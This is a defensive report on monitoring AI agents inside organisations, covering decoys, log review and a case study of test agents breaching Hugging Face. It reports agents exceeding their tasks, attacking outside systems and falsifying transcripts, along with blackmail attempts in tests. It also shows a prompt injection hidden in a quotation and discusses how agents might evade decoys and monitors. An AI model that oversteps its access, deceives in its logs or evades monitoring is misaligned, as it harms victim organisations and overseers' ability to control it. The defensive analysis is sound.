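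Voris, Song and colleagues (2019) combined decoys with behaviour profiles in a study of 160 people, described in *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling*. They report detecting intrusions within 15 minutes with 95% accuracy and at most one false alarm per 40 hours of activity. That rate is tolerable for one person, but a hundred agents working around the clock would produce up to 60 false alarms a day.

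Ben Salem also distinguishes between intruders and insiders. An intruder has no business opening any file on someone else's computer, so opening a decoy is itself evidence of an attack. An employee with legitimate access may open one innocently, so the evidence against her has to come from what she does with its contents. An agent inside an organisation is in the same position as the employee.

### Tests of decoys on agents

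An agent that indexes a shared drive will open every decoy on it, as the media players did. It also copies the decoys' text into the search index, so another agent may receive an extract without opening the file. Defenders could exempt the indexing agent's account from the alarm, but then reconnaissance by that agent would not trigger it. Recording four events separately makes more sense: listing a decoy's name, receiving an extract, opening the file and using something from it. Logging in with a planted password is much stronger evidence than listing the folder that contains it.

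Even the use of a decoy credential is not conclusive evidence of reconnaissance, because an agent can use one while trying to do its assigned job. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran several simulated attacks on a server that held protected records. In a single run of one attack, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched a debugging page, preferred the planted key it found there, and lost its access when it used that key. Ghifiardi recommends responses that defenders can reverse, such as the 15-minute block in this test.

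The same study tested agents instructed to obtain the records. In a test with only two decoy sessions, the agent ignored decoys placed beside a page that leaked a real key and took the real key. In a larger test, Ghifiardi replaced the real key on the page with a decoy, and the agent used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the real key by itself reduced successful thefts from 20 out of 20 to none, so the decoy improved detection but not prevention.

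For an office, this suggests putting decoys where an agent would look for sensitive local knowledge. A planted page about exceptions to the approval limits would be better than a fake bank statement in an old folder. Ghifiardi's results come from one synthetic server and small models of 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters. Those agents also had an explicit instruction to attack, so the results are weaker evidence about an agent that pursues an aim of its own.

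*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) places traps among an agent's tools to detect when instructions hidden in the data the agent reads have hijacked it. It adds three fake tools with names such as "exfiltrate data to attacker server", plants five fake credentials, and checks recipients and account numbers against an approved list. The system caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

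Most of that success came from the approved list rather than the decoys. On GPT-4o-mini, the list triggered 120 times and the fake tools 15 times. The fake credentials rarely triggered because the test agents used tools and did not browse the files containing the credentials. An agent quietly looking up approval limits would also have no reason to call a fake tool with an obviously malicious name.

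Rassul and Rashid found no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs and calculate an upper limit of 0.79% on the false-alarm rate. But those runs repeated 97 tasks five times each on one model. If the repetitions add little new information, the limit is nearer 3% by the rule of three. None of the tasks resembled indexing an entire drive, which is the kind of work most likely to trigger decoys by accident.

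An untouched decoy is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The agent may have found what it needed elsewhere, and agents can sometimes recognise decoys and avoid them, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes.

### Would a disguise succeed?

Hiding reconnaissance in ordinary work may be harder than the calculations suggest, because an agent can't always choose where to learn a fact. If only one document contains the fact, the agent has to open that document or infer the fact from something else. Defenders can list the documents that contain each sensitive fact and check how often innocent sessions open them. Suppose the limit above which two directors must sign appears in the purchasing policy, which 30% of sessions open, and in an audit manual that almost none open. An alarm on the manual is of little use unless the limit is removed from the policy.

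This argument is weaker because agents can infer facts they haven't read. Nobody in the Anthropic experiment wrote that Kyle was having an affair, but models worked it out from two short messages about a tie. Zhang and colleagues include cases in which an agent could infer a pregnancy from a list of purchases. After each task, they turned off the agent's tools and asked it a question designed to draw out a sensitive fact. Llama 3.3 70B disclosed the fact in 47% of cases, although an inspection of its tool calls had found unnecessary sensitive data in only 29%. In at least 17% of cases, it disclosed the fact when the inspection had found no such data. The test can't show whether the model had inferred the fact, guessed it, or read it in a form that the inspection missed.

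If an agent gathers useful facts across many sessions, it has to pass them to the session that acts on them. It could use a notes file, a shared folder or a message to another agent, and defenders can log when each is written and read. A note about approval limits written during a task about parking permits would be suspicious even if reading about those limits was not. The agent doesn't need to transfer anything, however, when one session is long enough to collect all the facts.

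Lack of feedback also makes hiding harder for an insider. In the theorem by Bash and colleagues, Alice can send on the order of √n bits if she knows a lower bound on the noise in Willie's channel. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only a smaller order. An agent that doesn't know how many approval reads are normal, or where the threshold is, faces a similar problem. It may not find out from experience either, because an alarm that only notifies a reviewer gives it no information. It does learn something from a refused request or a revoked credential. Blocking an agent therefore protects the data but also shows the agent that defenders were watching that read.

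A capable model may find out about the monitoring in other ways. The organisation's own documents might describe it, like the page the billing agent opened, and many common designs are public. Knowing about the monitoring might not change what the agent does, however. In *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016), people who knew in advance that a database contained monitored decoy records behaved no differently from those who did not. When Rassul and Rashid tested attacks that described a fake tool as a trap and told the agent not to use it, the agents still called the fake tools 87 times.

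Neither result is conclusive for an agent with its own aim. The agents in *AgentShield* were following an attacker's instructions, and people's reasons for misusing a database may not apply to a model. Some evidence also points the other way. When Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model attempted blackmail in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being evaluated and 55% of those where it said the scenario was real. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but the difference is large enough that defenders shouldn't assume monitored agents behave like unmonitored ones.

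Defenders can test how much their detector depends on secrecy. In staged cases of reconnaissance, they could give half the agents an accurate description of the monitoring and compare detection rates between the two groups. If the rate is much lower among the informed agents, the company should keep its thresholds and decoy list out of any document that an agent can open.

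## Reviewing the logs in time to act

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds before the agent acts on what it has learned. The FBI had a record of Robert Hanssen's searches but did not read it. Jack Teixeira's superiors saw what he was reading but left his access in place.

### Hanssen and Teixeira

Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. For the last six of those years he worked at the State Department, where his computer was connected to the FBI's case system. He frequently searched the system for his own name and address to check whether he was under investigation, and also found information about the bureau's most sensitive espionage cases. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found that the system could produce audit trails, but the FBI did not review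 them unless someone alleged wrongdoing. Investigators looking for the spy were pursuing a CIA employee, so waiting for an allegation would have sent reviewers to the wrong person's records.

In *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security*, the FBI's security chief explained that Hanssen could use the case system with his legitimate permissions and did not have to break in. A commission led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, concluded that Hanssen's searches could have alerted an auditor, according to Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002). Senser told Time that it's "kind of a clue" when someone searches for their own name and "dead drop" (a hiding place where spies leave material).

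An FBI agent might search for his own name to find a case he worked on, so a search that combines his name with words about an investigation is much better evidence than his name alone. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is probably a search for its own account name together with words such as "alert" or "investigation". A company can check old logs for such searches without waiting for an accusation.

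During this period, the FBI's computer specialists discovered that Hanssen had tried to install password-breaking software, and they referred the matter to a security manager. Hanssen said he had needed the software to connect a colour printer. He suffered no consequences, and nobody recorded the incident in his personnel or security file.

Teixeira was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted classified documents on Discord, a chat service. According to memos prosecutors filed in court, a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022. In October his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into such material. In January 2023 another superior saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. He kept his access, and the FBI arrested him in April.

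That December, the Air Force inspector general reported that some members of the unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents, and that a few had deliberately withheld the full details from security officials. If any of them had come forward, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months. His colleagues noticed the incidents because they could see what he was doing. No one works beside an AI agent to notice what it does, so someone has to be assigned to check its log, and that person needs the authority to stop the agent or quick access to someone who has it.

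### Working through an alert

Suppose an agent is booking a venue for a training course. At 16:05 an alarm fires because the agent has opened the finance director's leave calendar and then a page listing who can approve payments in her absence. The agent is now drafting an email to the venue.

The reviewer pauses the session and holds the email. Pausing is better than shutting the session down, which might delete the agent's working files. She copies the access log, the agent's notes, everything the model received at the start, and the versions of the documents it read, and she suspends any automatic deletion of these records. She does this before questioning the agent, because her questions would become part of the session.

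Next she puts the tool calls in order. The agent opened the venue's quotation at 15:58, the leave calendar at 16:01 and the list of approvers at 16:02. This could be innocent, since the quotation asks for a deposit by Friday and the agent may have been looking for someone who could authorise it. She checks this with the training manager, who says he paid the deposit last week. The agent might not have had that information, so she reads the whole quotation. The small print contains an instruction for AI assistants to name the acting approver in their reply.

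The reviewer searches for other sessions that opened documents from the same sender. She finds three, and in one of them an agent had sent the approver's name the day before. She can no longer protect the name, but she can warn the approver to expect a fraudulent invoice. She also blocks the sender and removes the list of approvers from the agent's account. A colleague finishes the booking.

In this example the fault lay with an outside attacker. Other evidence would have pointed elsewhere:

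| Where the fault lies | Evidence for it | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The request was vague, or impossible to complete as written | Correct the request and run it again |
| Permissions | An ordinary search returned sensitive material that the agent did not look for | Move the material or restrict access to it |
| Outside attacker | The agent's reading changed after it opened text from outside | Block the source and find every session that read it |
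| Model | The same reads recur without the outside text, or during unrelated tasks | Suspend every copy of that version and tell the developer |

The reviewer can distinguish between the last two explanations by rerunning the task with the instruction removed from the quotation. If the agent still looks up who approves payments, the planted text is probably not the whole explanation. But she should restrict the agent's access before she is sure of the cause. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wants investigators of serious incidents to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

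### Alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, people read the early alerts but did not stop the agents. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws, and its technical report on the incident describes its staff's response.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert for scanning of the internal network, which they traced to test agents | Investigated and let the test continue |
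| 5 July | Evidence that someone had taken administrator control of a shared software server | Took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | An alert for unusual account activity | Investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company | Contacted Hugging Face and found that the two incidents were connected |

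Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI's staff took 23 days from the first alert to discover what their agents had done. The June alert was correct and responders traced it to the right test, so a lower alarm threshold would not have prevented this delay. Responders also found that the agents were using the software server as an improvised message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of this at the time.

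The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show, within 30 minutes of being notified, that a serious alert is false. Its monitoring system is meant to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The pause rule might have stopped the June test, but it will also interrupt innocent work whenever an alert is hard to explain.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning, which access logs don't record, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this claim knowing what had happened, and it gives no false-positive rate. Responders had also already let the test continue after one correct alert, so another might not have changed their minds without the new rule.

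The task, the permissions and the model all contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, and some of them may be impossible. The agents shared credentials for the server, which let them communicate without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model involved for probing its surroundings, so fixing any impossible tasks would not have removed that tendency.

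Responders also had to search far beyond the session that triggered the alarm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. A reviewer who read only one of those nine sessions could have seen what the agent did but missed where the plan came from.

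Stopping every copy was difficult too. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on the 29th they found and stopped another version. Files can also outlast a session. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. After an alert, defenders should therefore look for leftover notes and credentials as well as active sessions.

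### Who had the useful log

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it could see what the intruder had done on its systems but did not know whose model was behind the attack. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI provided that information five days later. The companies made the connection by comparing evidence. The credentials OpenAI had found included two that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the same outside account appeared in both investigations.

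Hugging Face eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent, according to the company timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Its investigators matched the agent's logs, taken from an outside service where the agent had run code, with Hugging Face's own. Using both was better than using either alone, because the agent's logs contained the commands behind the actions and Hugging Face's logs could confirm that the actions had taken place.

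The comparison also checks the agent's records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records, but a reviewer who has only the agent's transcript can't tell whether every tool call in it is genuine.

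The delay was longer for the Australian Medicare statistics portal. An agent gained access in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. Until then, the government could not act on OpenAI's information. A company that discovers such access should therefore warn the affected organisation before completing its own investigation.

In May, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In (2026), advised that periodic assessments and reactive security were no longer enough on their own. In October it issued an advisory about AI agents that had exceeded their assigned tasks during research and testing and read Indian organisations' business records. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, none of those organisations detected the access themselves. They heard about it from the AI providers, who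 had found it in internal reviews. The advisory names neither the providers nor the organisations, so outsiders can't check how long it took to discover the access or what the victims' logs contained.

The cases also leave out any access that neither side discovered, so they don't show how often affected organisations miss an agent. All of them involve agents entering outside systems. An embedded agent that reads files it has permission to open may never scan a network or take over an account, the kinds of activity that alerted OpenAI. The cases are therefore better evidence about delays and divided records than about how easily defenders would detect reconnaissance inside an office.

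Some of the division of records also applies to agents that run on a vendor's servers, such as Grok Bot. A company should arrange access to the vendor's records before it needs them. *Eurasia Review* suggests that a notice of unauthorised access should identify the system, the approximate time, the kinds of data involved, the credential or other means of access, the steps taken to stop it and the evidence preserved. A vendor could use the same list to report on an agent inside a customer's office.

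### How quickly people can review

The reconstructed actions at Hugging Face span about 108 hours and average one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. At that rate, about 320 actions would occur in the hour that OpenAI's new rule allows for notification and a decision. Many agents produced these actions between them, so these rates are not the speed of one agent.

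A sponsored analysis in SC Media examined files covering less than nine hours of the intrusion and estimated that a human team would normally have spread the same work over weeks or months. That comparison is a judgement, but other attacks have also moved quickly. *Eurasia Review* cites an AI-assisted campaign in which an attacker gained control of a US high school's network accounts seven minutes after getting in.

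An ordinary office session could be over just as fast. At one tool call every ten seconds, 50 calls take a little over eight minutes. A reviewer who opens the alert half an hour later can't interrupt the session, but may still be able to stop a payment or warn someone.

How long an alert waits for review depends heavily on staffing. Suppose alerts arrive at random, averaging five an hour, and each takes about ten minutes to review. One reviewer would be busy 83% of the time, and in a standard queueing model the average alert would wait about 50 minutes before she opened it, because random bursts of alerts create a backlog. With a second reviewer, the average wait would fall to about two minutes.

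Those figures hold only if someone is always on duty. If reviewers leave at 18:00 and return at 9:00, an alert could go unread for 15 hours, or longer over a weekend. The intrusion at Hugging Face spread through the company's internal systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

AI can also help with reconstruction. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says the agents did in hours what would usually take days. The first commercial models it tried refused to process the attack data, so it switched to a model running on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An office's file log is less likely to trigger refusals but may be just as confidential, so a company should choose and test a model before an incident.

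AI review still needs checking. METR's investigation involved three researchers on site for a total of six days, about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly $400,000 in model use. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. A reviewer can check the few log entries behind an AI's conclusion fairly quickly, but finding what the AI missed is much harder.

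### Acting without waiting for an alert

An alert can prevent harm only if someone can respond in time. A reviewer usually has some time between an agent learning who approves payments and a fraudulent payment leaving the company. But a reviewer has almost no time if the agent reads a password file and its software immediately sends the contents elsewhere, as happened with NordLayer's coding assistant. The organisation should restrict that kind of access in advance.

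For the first kind, it can let the agent read freely but delay its next actions. Holding outgoing emails for 30 minutes only in sessions that triggered an alarm would slow down far fewer users than holding every email, and in the two-reviewer example it would give staff time to deal with most alerts. It wouldn't help with sessions that triggered no alarm, so payments and permission changes may need a delay or approval in every session. If an alert arrives outside working hours, the hold has to last until someone reads the alert.

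Requiring approval before a read makes sense when few tasks need the material. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and each approval takes one minute. If 30% of the sessions need the staff directory, approvals would take 50 hours of staff time a day. If only 0.1% need the list of emergency approvers, approvals would take ten minutes a day. Approvers may also grow careless, as reviewers may after many false alarms.

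A second model can approve requests faster than a person. OpenAI offers a mode for its coding agent in which, before a tool call that requires elevated permissions runs, another model reviews it and either blocks it if it is risky or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face session tested. But an embedded agent needs no elevated permission to read an approvals page, so this kind of check would not cover that read unless the company required a review for such pages.

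Cutting permissions protects even against an agent that no detector would flag, but some legitimate work will need the missing material. Without access to the legal archive, for example, an agent would miss the side letter to the cleaning contract. Such losses are harder to count than false alarms, because an agent may complete the task without reporting that it lacked a document.

If restrictions get in the way of urgent work, people may remove them altogether. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior FBI officials lifted many of the access restrictions on the case system that Hanssen had exploited, only months after his arrest. Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002) reports that the restrictions had apparently slowed the investigation of the attacks. Hospitals often have a "break the glass" option, which gives staff immediate access in an emergency and marks the access for later review.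 A company could offer the same for agents, but let only the responsible person use it, because if the agent could grant itself emergency access, the restriction would only record the access, not prevent it.
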